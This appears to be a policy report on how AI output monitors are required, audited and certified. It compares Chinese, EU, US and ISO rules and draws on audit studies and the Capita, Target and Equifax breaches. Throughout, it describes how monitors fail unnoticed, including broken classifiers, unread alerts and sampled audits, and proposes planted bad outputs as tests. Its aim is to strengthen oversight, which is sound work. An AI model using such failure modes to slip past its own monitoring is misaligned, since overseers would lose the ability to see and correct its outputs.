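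The refusal tests are a better pattern for a rule on monitoring, because they limit both how often a model answers questions it should refuse and how often it refuses questions it should answer. A model that refused every question would pass the first test but fail the second. The questions it should answer include ones about China's political system and history, so a provider cannot just make its model avoid these subjects. The two limits correspond to the minimum detection rate and maximum false alarm rate in a rule based on seeded tests.

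The quality of any such test depends on who writes the questions. Under the 2024 text, providers could build their own question bank and assess themselves, or hire an outside assessor. If they assessed themselves, the legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety assessment and for legal compliance had to sign the report. The 2025 standard also suggests that providers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. This is sensible, but the standard does not require providers to keep the questions they use for training out of the final test, so a model could score well on questions it was trained on and still fail on new ones.

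The 2025 revision also moved the sampling method and the refusal rates, which were requirements in the 2024 version, to an appendix labelled as reference material. The main text keeps the 90 per cent rule as a requirement. It also still requires models to refuse obviously harmful questions and answer the rest, but no longer sets percentages for this. In its translation of the standard, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the intense competition in China's AI industry.

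### Monitoring a Chinese service in use

These tests normally take place before a service launches and again after important updates to the model. Once the service is running, much of the monitoring covers what users type rather than what the model replies. Providers must watch continuously for malicious inputs and use keywords, classifiers or other means to detect users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" content. The 2024 text told providers to take measures such as suspending service after three such entries in a row or five in a day. The 2025 standard lets providers choose how many entries trigger these measures.

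The standard is less detailed about outputs in use. Providers must set up regular monitoring and evaluation, deal promptly with the safety problems they find and retrain the model to correct them. They must also employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. The listed duties of these staff are to follow national policy and analyse complaints from outsiders, so a provider could meet the staffing requirement without having any of them examine a random sample of answers.

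The standard has more specific requirements for services that run on the user's own device. They must review generated content using keyword lists or similar technology, and keep safety logs. However, the standard does not specify how much bad content the review must catch. Keyword lists would miss many of the customer-service assistant's worst answers, because dangerous advice about cleaning products can contain only ordinary words.

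The assessment methods are divided in the same way. For the 90 per cent rule, the assessor asks the model questions and counts the acceptable answers. For monitoring in use, the assessor reads documents, logs and records, and interviews the monitoring staff to check that they understand their duties and can perform them. Logs are better evidence than a written policy because they show that something happened, but they do not show what the monitor missed.

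Two other checks come closer to testing a live safeguard. For intellectual property, the assessor enters test questions through the service's interface and checks whether it handles the risk of infringement effectively. For complaints, the assessor checks that the channel works and that the provider's records show it meets its own time limits. Neither check has a numerical pass mark, but the first is close to a seeded test. An assessor could also enter questions that seek dangerous advice, then wait to see whether anyone responded.

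The Chinese standard even uses a number to illustrate how easily users should be able to stop a provider from training on their data, giving no more than four clicks as an example. It covers 31 kinds of risk with a list and a sample, which weakens the claim that AI outputs are too varied for any numerical rule. This is not evidence that the numbers make services safer, since a pass rate on questions the provider wrote may have little connection with what users see.

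### The White House accord

The latest US initiative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with six companies that build the most capable models and the hardware they run on: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

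The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed the first deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* in The Jerusalem Post. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Stan (2026) also reports January dates for board reviews.

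Both the internal team and the auditor are responsible for monitoring the safety of the company's models. That could mean sending dangerous requests to a live service every week or reading a safety report once a year. The control standards may settle which is required. Companies must hire their auditors a month before those standards are due, so the first contracts may have to leave the tests unspecified.

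The task force also told AI companies in October to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. As under the EU AI Act, a company can report only the incidents it notices.

### The instruments compared

The table below shows which steps of the monitoring chain these texts cover, along with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. It includes recommendations as well as requirements, so a text with a full row is not necessarily strict. Time limits are rare and mostly apply to reporting an incident rather than stopping a bad output. Apart from the accord, whose control standards are still to come, none of the texts sets a minimum detection rate for a monitor in use.

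| Instrument | Record | Detect | Alert | Respond in time | Who sets the level of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (voluntary, certifiable) | Logs while the system is in use; contents left open | Output monitoring recommended; checks that chosen controls work required | A channel for outsiders to report harm | Correct known faults; no time limit | The organisation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (binding) | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Active collection of performance data; human oversight | Deployers report risks; providers report serious incidents within two to 15 days | Deployers suspend a system that may present a risk | The provider |
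| NIST framework (voluntary) | Left to the organisation | Monitoring of behaviour in production | Channels for users to report problems | Response times form part of the safety metrics | The organisation |
| EU code of practice (voluntary, supports binding duties) | Left largely to the developer | Monitoring after release for systemic risks | Reports of serious incidents by fixed deadlines | Further safeguards if risk becomes unacceptable | The developer |
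| OMB M-25-21 (binding on US agencies) | Left to the agency | Testing and periodic human review, where feasible | Feedback from users and the public | Mitigate problems; stop uses that do not comply | The agency |
| US bank guidance (not enforceable, excludes generative AI) | Left to the bank | Comparison of outputs with real outcomes | Monitoring reports | Adjust or rebuild the model; no time limit | The bank |
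| China's GB/T 45654-2025 (recommended, supports official filing) | Monitoring records; safety logs on devices | Regular monitoring; review of outputs on devices | A complaints channel | Act "promptly"; the provider sets time limits for complaints | The standard, for answers to test questions; the provider, for monitoring |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Open | An internal team and an outside auditor monitor model safety | Companies report incidents to the task force | Open | Open until the control standards appear |

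## Whether auditors would notice a monitor that does not work

When an organisation sets its own level of performance, someone must still check whether its monitor reaches that level. In the earlier certificate example, a working monitor was worth buying only if an auditor had more than a 60 per cent chance of noticing that the organisation lacked one. No one seems to have measured that chance directly for AI monitors. But audit rules set out what an auditor must examine, and researchers have tested auditors and certifiers in other fields.

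### How a certifier checks ISO/IEC 42001

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays a certification body. If the certifier is accredited, it follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and the accreditation body watches some of its auditors at work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds rules for AI, including what the audit team must know about the subject and how long the audit should take.

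The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors mainly read documents, which for the customer-service company would include the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the monitoring procedure. In stage 2 they interview staff, watch them work and read records to check whether the company does what the documents describe and whether the management system is effective. A major nonconformity is one that affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. If the auditors find one, the company gets no certificate until it has corrected the problem and the certifier has verified the correction. For a minor nonconformity, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough.

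This procedure should catch a monitor that exists only on paper. A competent auditor will ask to see last month's alerts, and the company will have none to show. A monitor that runs but misses most bad answers is much harder to catch.

Auditors might not notice a monitor that does not work because they check samples, and what they find depends on what they sample. The assistant's monitor in the first example raised 380 correct alerts and about 1,900 false ones a day. An auditor might pick 25 of these alerts, confirm that a reviewer closed each one on time and reasonably conclude that the procedure works. But the monitor also missed 120 bad answers a day, which would not appear in any sample of alerts.

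The auditor could read answers that the monitor did not flag, but the bad answers it missed are rare. A random sample of 25 unflagged answers has a 3 per cent chance of including one. Even if the monitor caught nothing, 25 random answers would include a bad one about 12 per cent of the time, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. The 12 per cent figure is close to the 10 per cent assumed in the certificate example.

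An auditor can test a monitor far better by planting bad answers. Suppose the auditor feeds 20 of them through the live service and passes the monitor if it flags at least 16. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of such answers will pass about 96 times in 100, and one that catches half will pass less than once in 100.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the auditor to test whether a monitor works. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) point out in *CEDAR-42001* that a conformity assessment does not validate the technical safety or security of the AI system. Clause 8.3 requires the company to verify that its risk treatment works, and the auditor checks that the company has done so. An auditor may ask for a live demonstration, but may also accept the company's own test report.

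Surveillance audits may also happen only once a year, so if a software update disconnects the monitor a week after one audit, it could stay disconnected until the next. Dina (2026), in *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*, reports a similar example from Lewis Carhart, the chief executive of a compliance software company. A business passes its security audit, and two weeks later it deploys an AI agent that can reach customer data. Carhart says the audit remains valid but was never designed to show what changed afterwards. Carhart's company sells continuous monitoring, so Carhart has an interest in saying this, but it is true of any annual audit.

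The table lists some ways in which a monitor can fail and what an auditor would probably see.

| Fault | What an auditor would probably see | A cheap way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched the monitor on | No alerts and no test results | Ask for last month's alerts |
| The logs leave out the answers | Times and error codes | Pick a customer complaint and ask for the answer behind it |
| The monitor misses most bad answers | Tidy records of the alerts it did raise | Plant known bad answers |
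| Alerts go to an inbox that nobody reads | Alerts with no recorded response | Compare the time of each alert with the time of the response |
| The monitor stopped working after the last visit | Nothing until the next visit | Run a small automatic test every day |

### A company that conforms on nine points in ten

Surve and colleagues show that a high rate of conformity can provide little information. They wrote an audit file for Meridian Robotics, an invented company that develops and operates autonomous mobile robots, and broke Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 into 159 questions. An assessor answered the questions from the file.

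Meridian was designed to be good at conventional safety but weaker at managing AI. It had an independent emergency stop and validated stopping distances, but it did not monitor how well its models performed in service and had not defined how people should oversee the robots. Its statement of applicability also listed some controls as implemented, although the file contained no evidence that anyone operated them.

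Of the 159 items, 143 (89.9 per cent) conformed. The assessor also scored each item from 0 to 4 on five aspects of maturity. Surve and colleagues averaged the scores for three of these, monitoring, improvement and coordination across the parts of the system, and counted an average of 2.5 or more as high assurance. Only 49 of the 143 conforming items (34.3 per cent) reached that level. The share ranged from 22.4 to 46.2 per cent when they changed the threshold or how they combined the scores. Monitoring averaged 1.86 across the company, compared with 2.78 for traceability, which reflects how well the evidence supports a practice. The monitoring score covers the monitoring of every management practice, not just output monitoring.

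Surve and colleagues wrote both the evidence and the scoring rules, so, as they acknowledge, these percentages describe an invented case. Such a case can show that conformity and assurance can differ, and that a method can distinguish them. It can't show how many certified companies resemble Meridian, or whether two auditors would give it the same scores. A low score means that the evidence is thin, not that a control has been found to fail.

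The 89.9 per cent is also less damning than it looks, because certification does not depend on an overall score. Seven of the items were major nonconformities, which Meridian would have to correct before it could be certified. But the assessor had a file that openly contained the company's contradictions. A real auditor might miss them, because an audit lasts only a few days and the company has had months to decide what to show.

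Hindsight makes an assessor's job easier too. Surve and colleagues applied the same questions to a 2023 accident after investigators had already worked out what to look for. A Cruise robotaxi had stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then pulled over with the person still underneath, and remote staff could not intervene before it finished moving. The researchers could answer 51 of the questions from the public record, and 50 of the answers were nonconformities.

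### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Most high-risk AI systems in the EU will reach the market without an outside audit. In every Annex III field except biometrics, the provider assesses its own compliance under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The provider of the CV tool checks its quality management system against Article 17 and examines its technical documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the tool.

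Annex VI requires the provider to verify that its post-market monitoring is consistent with the technical documentation. A provider whose plan is to count complaints would pass this check by counting complaints, even though the plan itself would probably breach Article 72. The provider should notice the breach when it examines the documentation, but the person who would have to object works for the company that wrote the plan.

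Outside assessors examine some AI systems. A provider of biometric AI needs one, called a notified body, unless it follows harmonised standards or the common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. AI in medical devices and other regulated products goes through whatever assessment the product law requires. When a notified body examines an AI system under the Act's own procedure and is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. This duty is stronger than anything in ISO certification, but it concerns whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It does not specifically require anyone to plant bad outputs and check whether a monitor catches them.

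The first outsider to examine the CV tool closely may be a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. It can demand documents and data, and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. If the documents are not enough to establish whether there has been a breach, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise technical tests. Any such test will probably follow a complaint or an incident, and rejected applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain.

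Even under self-assessment, large enough penalties can give a provider a reason to monitor properly. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's duties, with a lower limit for small firms. In the certificate example, proper monitoring costs €400,000 a year and saves the provider €100,000, leaving a net cost of €300,000. If the provider expected a fine of €15 million, a 2 per cent chance each year of being caught would be enough to justify that cost. If it expected a fine of €1 million, the chance would have to be 30 per cent. Nobody knows which case is more realistic, because these duties do not apply yet.

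### Testing the certifiers with planted flaws

Online payments provide better evidence about how often certifiers miss problems. Every shop that accepts payment cards has to meet the card industry's security standard, PCI DSS. Most online shops show that they meet it by answering a questionnaire and, every quarter, having a service scan their website from outside. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested these scanning services by giving them a website that should have failed.

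Researchers built an online shop from popular open-source software and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of them from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those before passing. The researchers then tested six scanning services, four approved by the card industry's security council and two unapproved. With each service, they fixed only what it required and ordered new scans until it certified the shop.

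All six services certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The best service found 21 of the 29 detectable flaws and the worst found seven. When certified, the shop still had between seven and 25 flaws, depending on the service. None of the services objected that customers' login details travelled over an unencrypted connection, and none noticed that two login forms let an attacker send commands to the database.

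Some of the failures came after the flaw had been detected. A customer database that anyone on the internet can reach is supposed to mean automatic failure, but some services reported this flaw and issued a certificate anyway. Like a monitor, an audit needs a working process for responding to the problems it detects.

The four approved services each found between 16 and 21 flaws, while the two unapproved ones found 16 and seven. To be approved, a service must pass a test on a purpose-built website under the council's supervision, which is essentially a seeded test of the certifier. The approved services had presumably passed it, yet each missed at least eight flaws on the researchers' site. A seeded test gives less assurance about faults that it does not include.

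Rahaman and colleagues then ran a lighter scan of their own on 1,203 real online shops. They found at least one violation of the standard at 94 per cent of the shops, and one that should have disqualified the shop at 86 per cent. These figures are evidence about the shops' security and fit the scanners' poor performance, but they do not show how many of the shops had recently passed a scan.

The study did not test on-site audits, in which an assessor checks configurations and interviews employees. Most shops do not need one, and the researchers could not have tested these audits unless the firms that perform them cooperated. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to ISO/IEC 42001, because its audits are much more like on-site audits than scans. An assessor who asked to see the shop's login page might have spotted the unencrypted connection within minutes.

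In other respects the scanners had an easier job than an ISO auditor would. They examined the live website, whereas an auditor may never examine a live monitor. Many of the website's flaws were also standard ones, such as an expired security certificate, while a monitor that misses four in five bad answers has no such visible defect.

The experiment cost only $1,198 in fees, partly because two services offered free trials. An accreditation body could test AI certifiers the same way, by sending them a company whose monitor is known to be weak. This would cost much more, since the company would need staff for the auditors to interview, but it would measure the chance that auditors discover the weakness, which is now a guess.

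### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may also notice a failure and choose not to report it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied this in a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

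The researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new arrangement. These plants no longer chose their own auditors. Each was randomly assigned one, who earned a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept the old system.

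Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in their chimney smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with those under the old system.

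This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers randomly chose which plants got the new arrangement. It is less clear which part of the arrangement caused the effect, since they changed how auditors were chosen, where the fee came from and how accuracy was checked all at once.

Companies also choose and pay their ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, so these certifiers have the same conflict of interest. Accreditation bodies provide some supervision, and AI certifiers are not necessarily as compromised as Gujarat's auditors were. More importantly, Gujarat's auditors had to report a number that an engineer with the right instrument could check, whereas an ISO auditor can read a weak monitor's procedure and approve it without reporting anything false. Paying that auditor from a central fund would remove a reason to be lenient but would not produce a measurement. The Gujarat reforms would be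 most useful for a seeded test, because a second tester can repeat it and compare the results.

### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 former customers accused Delve, a US compliance start-up once valued at $300 million, of something worse than lenient auditing. Delve sells software that helps companies obtain security reports and certificates quickly. Its main product concerns SOC 2, a report in which an independent accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data. Unlike the basic kind, a Type II report covers whether the controls worked over a period of months. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, corporate buyers tend to make no further enquiries once they have seen a SOC 2 report.

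*Delve*, which anonymous accusers published in March under the name DeepDelver (2026), alleges that Delve gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, that it wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that the auditors signed without checking. DeepDelver's company says it was offered SOC 2 for $15,000 and bargained the price down to $6,000, with an ISO 27001 certificate and 200 hours of security testing included. That price allows at most $30 for each hour of testing, even if everything else was free.

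Using a leaked spreadsheet that linked to draft reports, DeepDelver found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, according to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*. All 259 Type II reports had the same auditor's conclusion, word for word, and the same grammatical mistake in a sentence stating that there had been no security incidents. WeMoral sells software for whistleblowers, so it has a commercial interest in the story. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the accusations extend to ISO 27001, the security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, and that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable.

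Delve denies the allegations. In The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve's founders call them a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. According to Infinity Compliance (2026), Delve also says it has "never signed an audit report" because independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final documents. On this account, the drafts were only templates. Shared templates would explain much of the identical wording, but they would not easily explain identical conclusions about 259 different companies.

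The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory in early April, and Delve offered its customers free new audits. According to WeMoral, a class action in a California federal court then named the company over "sham security audits". The accusations are unproven.

The repeated sentence about security incidents points to a problem that honest auditors also face. If a company reports no incidents, an auditor has no response to examine. Similarly, an AI monitor that never raises an alert leaves the same empty record whether the assistant gave no bad answers or gave 500 that the monitor missed. If someone plants a bad answer, the auditor can check whether the monitor raises an alert and how the company responds.

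A month before the accusations, the Journal of Accountancy had already reported warnings that promises of faster and cheaper reports threatened the credibility of such examinations. In May the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, sent an alert to the peer reviewers who check audit firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy (2026) explains that a firm's SOC 2 engagements do not meet professional standards if their reports, risk assessments and tests are identical.

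Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* adds that reviewers may need to compare about five engagements, because a single file can look sound on its own. Bodies that accredit AI certifiers could make the same comparison with little effort. It would expose a certifier that copied its reports, but not one that wrote a new report for each client without testing any of their monitors.

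## What information security shows about compliance and breaches

A stricter audit helps only if meeting the standard makes harm less likely. Information security offers better evidence on this than AI does, because firms have bought required safeguards for many years while researchers, insurers and regulators counted breaches. The statistics suggest that controls reduce breaches when firms really use them, but in some of the best-known breaches the firm already had a monitor.

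### Security tools in American hospitals

Angst, Block and colleagues, in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, matched data on US hospitals from 2005 to 2013 with 938 reported data breaches. The hospital data covered 3,998 hospitals in the first year and 5,882 in the last. They counted each hospital's security tools from a list that included firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection. They expected the tools to be less effective where adoption was "symbolic", which they illustrate with a house that has an alarm sticker in the window but no alarm. This is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

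Across all the hospitals, those with more tools had more breaches. Outsiders can't see whether a hospital has adopted a tool symbolically, so Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. In the group they call substantive adopters, the risk rose between 2005 and 2006 and then stayed roughly level. Among those they call symbolic adopters, it kept rising, and it rose faster at hospitals with more tools. Each extra tool was associated with about 6 per cent more growth per year in the odds of a breach. By 2013, the model's estimate of the yearly probability of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive ones.

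This is weaker support for the sceptics than it looks, because the model used breaches to identify the two groups, so it is partly true by construction that one group had more of them. The kinds of hospital in each group are more informative. Symbolic adopters tended to be older, smaller, run for profit, and slower to take up new technology, mostly as the theory predicted. Angst and colleagues also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic adopters, but found the opposite. But a small, old hospital may also suffer breaches because it is short of money. The symbolic group must also have been small, because only about 2 per cent of hospitals had a breach in 2013, and a group whose risk was 38 percentage points higher can't have included many more than one hospital in 20.

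The breach counts also have weaknesses. When a health system reported a breach, the researchers counted it for every hospital in the system, reasoning that most hospitals share patient records. They found 515 hospitals with a breach between 2005 and 2010, while an earlier study had found 234. The counts also include only breaches that somebody discovered and reported. A hospital that installs an intrusion detector will probably discover more breaches, which could make the detector look harmful. Judging AI monitoring by the number of bad outputs that companies report would have the same problem.

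Overall risk rose over the period. Among the substantive adopters it stopped rising, but even there it did not fall. Angst and colleagues reasonably describe this as preventing losses, but it is a modest return on years of investment.

### More controls and fewer incidents

Firms often buy security after an attack, and firms that expect attacks buy more of it. For both reasons, firms with more controls tend to have more incidents, even if the controls work. Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to remove this distortion using an official survey of Israeli firms. The survey covered 20 security controls and whether the firm had had to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. Answering was compulsory, and 81 per cent of the 2,500 firms that received it replied.

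The raw figures look like those from the hospitals. Each additional control was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident. So the researchers took the 993 firms that knew about a government security directive from June 2017 and compared the 384 that had fully implemented it with the rest. Firms that took the directive seriously had probably installed their controls before the period the survey asked about, so their controls mostly came before any incidents they reported.

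The calculation takes two steps. Firms that had implemented the directive were 15 points more likely than otherwise similar firms to have all of six basic controls: strong passwords, up-to-date systems, supported software, two-factor authentication, malware detection and encryption. The published estimates imply that they were also about 6 points less likely to have handled an incident. If the six controls explain that whole difference, the effect of having them is

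0.058 / 0.154 ≈ 0.38

or 38 percentage points. For the firms most at risk, large ones with high revenues that sell online and use cloud services, this would cut the chance of an incident from 80 to 42 per cent.

That would be an impressive result for six fairly ordinary measures, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The method also assumes that the directive affects incidents only through the controls. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may also train their staff better or react faster. If half of the 6-point difference came from such habits, the effect of the controls would fall to 19 points. Gandal and colleagues argue that another error makes their estimate too low, because some firms may have implemented the directive in response to an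 attack. The firms also self-reported their data, and "incident" included failed attempts.

Even so, this is better evidence on cause and effect than a simple comparison, and it favours controls. Gandal and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Kwon and Johnson that lends some support. It found that hospitals that invested in security before suffering a breach were less likely to have one later.

British evidence on certification comes from Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme launched in 2014 that covers five areas of technical control against common internet attacks. At the basic level, a firm assesses itself and a certifier checks its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical tests. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre, reports that certified organisations are 92 per cent less likely to make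 a claim on their cyber insurance. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. The *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives an earlier figure of 80 per cent fewer claims for certified organisations than for uncertified ones with the same policy.

Neither comparison adjusts for differences between organisations that seek a certificate and those that don't. According to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held one in early 2024, less than 1 per cent. In DSIT's surveys, users of the scheme rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 among organisations that had never held the certificate. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. In *Cybercrime*,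 a written answer to Parliament, the minister Narayan (2025) acknowledged that the government does not know whether certified organisations had reported a cyber incident in the past year.

Self-selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. If the certificate and its controls had no effect, uncertified organisations would have to be about 12 times as likely to claim for other reasons. An earlier technical evaluation that DSIT cites found that the controls dealt with 99 per cent of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined, and that none were dealt with without them.

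Evidence on management system certificates is thinner. Gandal and colleagues mention a 2022 study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, which found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security. Of the 53 organisations in DSIT's survey that held an ISO 27001 certificate but had never held Cyber Essentials, 42 per cent (about 22) met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small and self-reported, and some organisations may have had good alternatives to the missing controls. Still, the result suggests that a certified management system does not guarantee specific basic safeguards.

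Most of this favourable evidence concerns safeguards that are easy to check once set up, such as two-factor authentication, which is either on or off. Of the six Israeli controls, only malware detection is much like runtime output monitoring, and even then the survey question was whether a firm had the means to respond, not how quickly it responded.

### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examines what would go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard to the letter, whereas the hospital study is about firms that adopt safeguards half-heartedly. The researchers read three American standards line by line: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card standard PCI DSS, and a standard for the electricity grid. At least three researchers examined each standard, and they recorded every provision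 that could leave a fully compliant organisation insecure.

The researchers found 148 such problems. Four outside experts reviewed 49 of them, confirmed 36, called 10 plausible and rejected three. The confirmation rate doesn't apply to the full 148, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious problems when choosing which to send. The experts who reviewed the tax rules thought the problems were less likely to cause trouble than the researchers did.

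Several of the problems would weaken a monitoring chain. The tax rules require an inventory of the devices on a network but don't require checking it against the devices that should be there, so an intruder's machine could be listed as legitimate. They also require a review of access policies after any "significant change" but don't define "significant" or say who should do the review. The researchers found ten technical controls in PCI DSS that require an action but set no timeline for it. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise sets no timeline for correcting known faults.

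A firm can do more than a standard requires. New York City's cyber security agency, where two of the experts worked, solved the inventory problem with a system that alerted staff whenever a new device joined the network, though the tax rules did not require it. In the agency's last audit, three auditors used the standard as a line-by-line checklist, and the compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for them.

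Stevens and colleagues show that compliance can leave security holes, but they do not show how often attackers exploit them. They also did not compare compliant organisations with non-compliant ones, so their findings are consistent with all three standards doing more good than harm.

### Fifty-eight hours at Capita

Capita is a British outsourcing company whose work includes running pension schemes. In March 2023 attackers stole the personal data of about 6.6 million people from its systems. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated and fined two Capita companies a total of £14 million. The main events, as set out in the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025), were these:

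| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March, 07:52 | Malicious file reaches an employee's device |
| 22 March, 08:00 | Security software raises a high-priority alert |
| 22 March, about 08:50 | A second alert warns of a missed response target |
| 22 March, 12:21 | Attacker logs in with a powerful administrator account |
| 24 March, 18:07 | Staff quarantine the device |
| 29 March, 17:26 | Attacker begins copying data out of the network |
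| 31 March | Attacker deploys ransomware and resets passwords |

The first three steps of the monitoring chain worked. The software recorded the malicious activity, recognised it and alerted the security centre within ten minutes. The alert described the threat in plain English and pointed staff to written instructions for dealing with it. The check on the response also worked, since it produced the second alert, but then almost nothing happened for two days.

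Capita says its software stopped the malicious process automatically, but according to the ICO, the process had already downloaded the tools that gave the attacker a foothold. Only a person could cut the device off from the network, and the attacker no longer needed it by the time somebody did. The ICO concluded that a response within the one-hour target, or even within four hours, would probably have prevented the theft. Capita had also not properly separated its administrator accounts, a weakness that testers or staff had flagged at least three times, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025).

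This delay was extreme, but Capita routinely missed its target of responding to 95 per cent of high-priority alerts within an hour. In the five months from November 2022, it responded to between 19 and 29 per cent in time. The centre often had only one analyst on a shift, while the ICO thought three would be typical for a company of Capita's size. Capita blamed an unusually high number of alerts. The daily number of high-priority alerts did double that March, but the centre had performed even worse in December and January, when there were fewer alerts. A better detector would have made little difference, because the centre answered so few alerts on time.

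Capita's managers knew about the problem. They received a proposal for improvements in September 2022 and approved it the following January, two months before the attack. Measuring a control, finding it weak and planning to improve it is much of what a management system standard requires. If the improvement has no deadline, a company can do all of this and still have only one analyst on duty when an alert arrives.

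Capita argued that its one-hour target was internal and deliberately ambitious, and that the ICO had exceeded its powers by relying on it. The dispute also matters for AI rules because, if regulators hold firms to their own targets, cautious firms will set easier ones, just as a manager who wants a clean ISO/IEC 42001 audit has a reason to choose easy objectives. The ICO partly avoided this problem by looking at 16 similar security services, so a company with no target of its own could still have lost the argument. Those services' targets ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged just over one hour.

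None of the standards the ICO consulted gave an exact response time. The ISO 27001 guidance it quotes recommends dedicated staff and procedures for responding "in a timely manner". UK data protection law is also general, requiring "appropriate" security, including regular tests of whether the measures work. This general duty was enough to support a large fine, but the decision came two and a half years after the theft.

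### Target and Equifax

In late 2013 attackers stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target. A 2014 staff report for the US Senate's commerce committee, based largely on press accounts, found that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings while the attackers were installing their software. Target said its security team had looked at the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up.

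As at Capita, the failure was in the response to the alert, not in detection. Capita's staff left the alert waiting, whereas Target's staff, by the company's account, assessed the activity and misjudged it. Hiring more analysts might not have helped Target, because people who receive many false alarms may learn to dismiss real ones too.

In 2017, attackers spent about 76 days in the systems of the credit bureau Equifax and took personal data on more than 145 million people. Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack, but to read encrypted traffic the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file used to verify a computer's identity. The certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through uninspected. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that this had gone on for about ten months before the breach. A House of Representatives committee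 put the whole period at 19 months. Once staff replaced the certificate, they quickly noticed suspicious traffic.

Equifax's monitor failed to detect the attack, and the absence of alerts looked like a sign that nothing was wrong. An AI output monitor can fail in the same way if, for instance, an update changes the format of the assistant's answers and the classifier can no longer read them. A daily test that planted a harmless imitation attack would have revealed the fault at Equifax almost at once, provided somebody noticed that no alarm went off.

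### Why breaches alone cannot show that standards fail

These cases do not establish that certificates are worthless. Target comes closest to showing it. Stevens and colleagues note that auditors certified the company as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and the breach followed in November. The evidence is much weaker for Capita. The ICO describes the company as accredited to ISO 27001, but gives neither the date of the certificate nor the parts of the business it covered. An ISO 27001 certificate applies only to a stated scope, which may be one office or one service. The Capita and Equifax breaches would count against a standard only if a valid certificate were shown to cover the systems the attackers entered.

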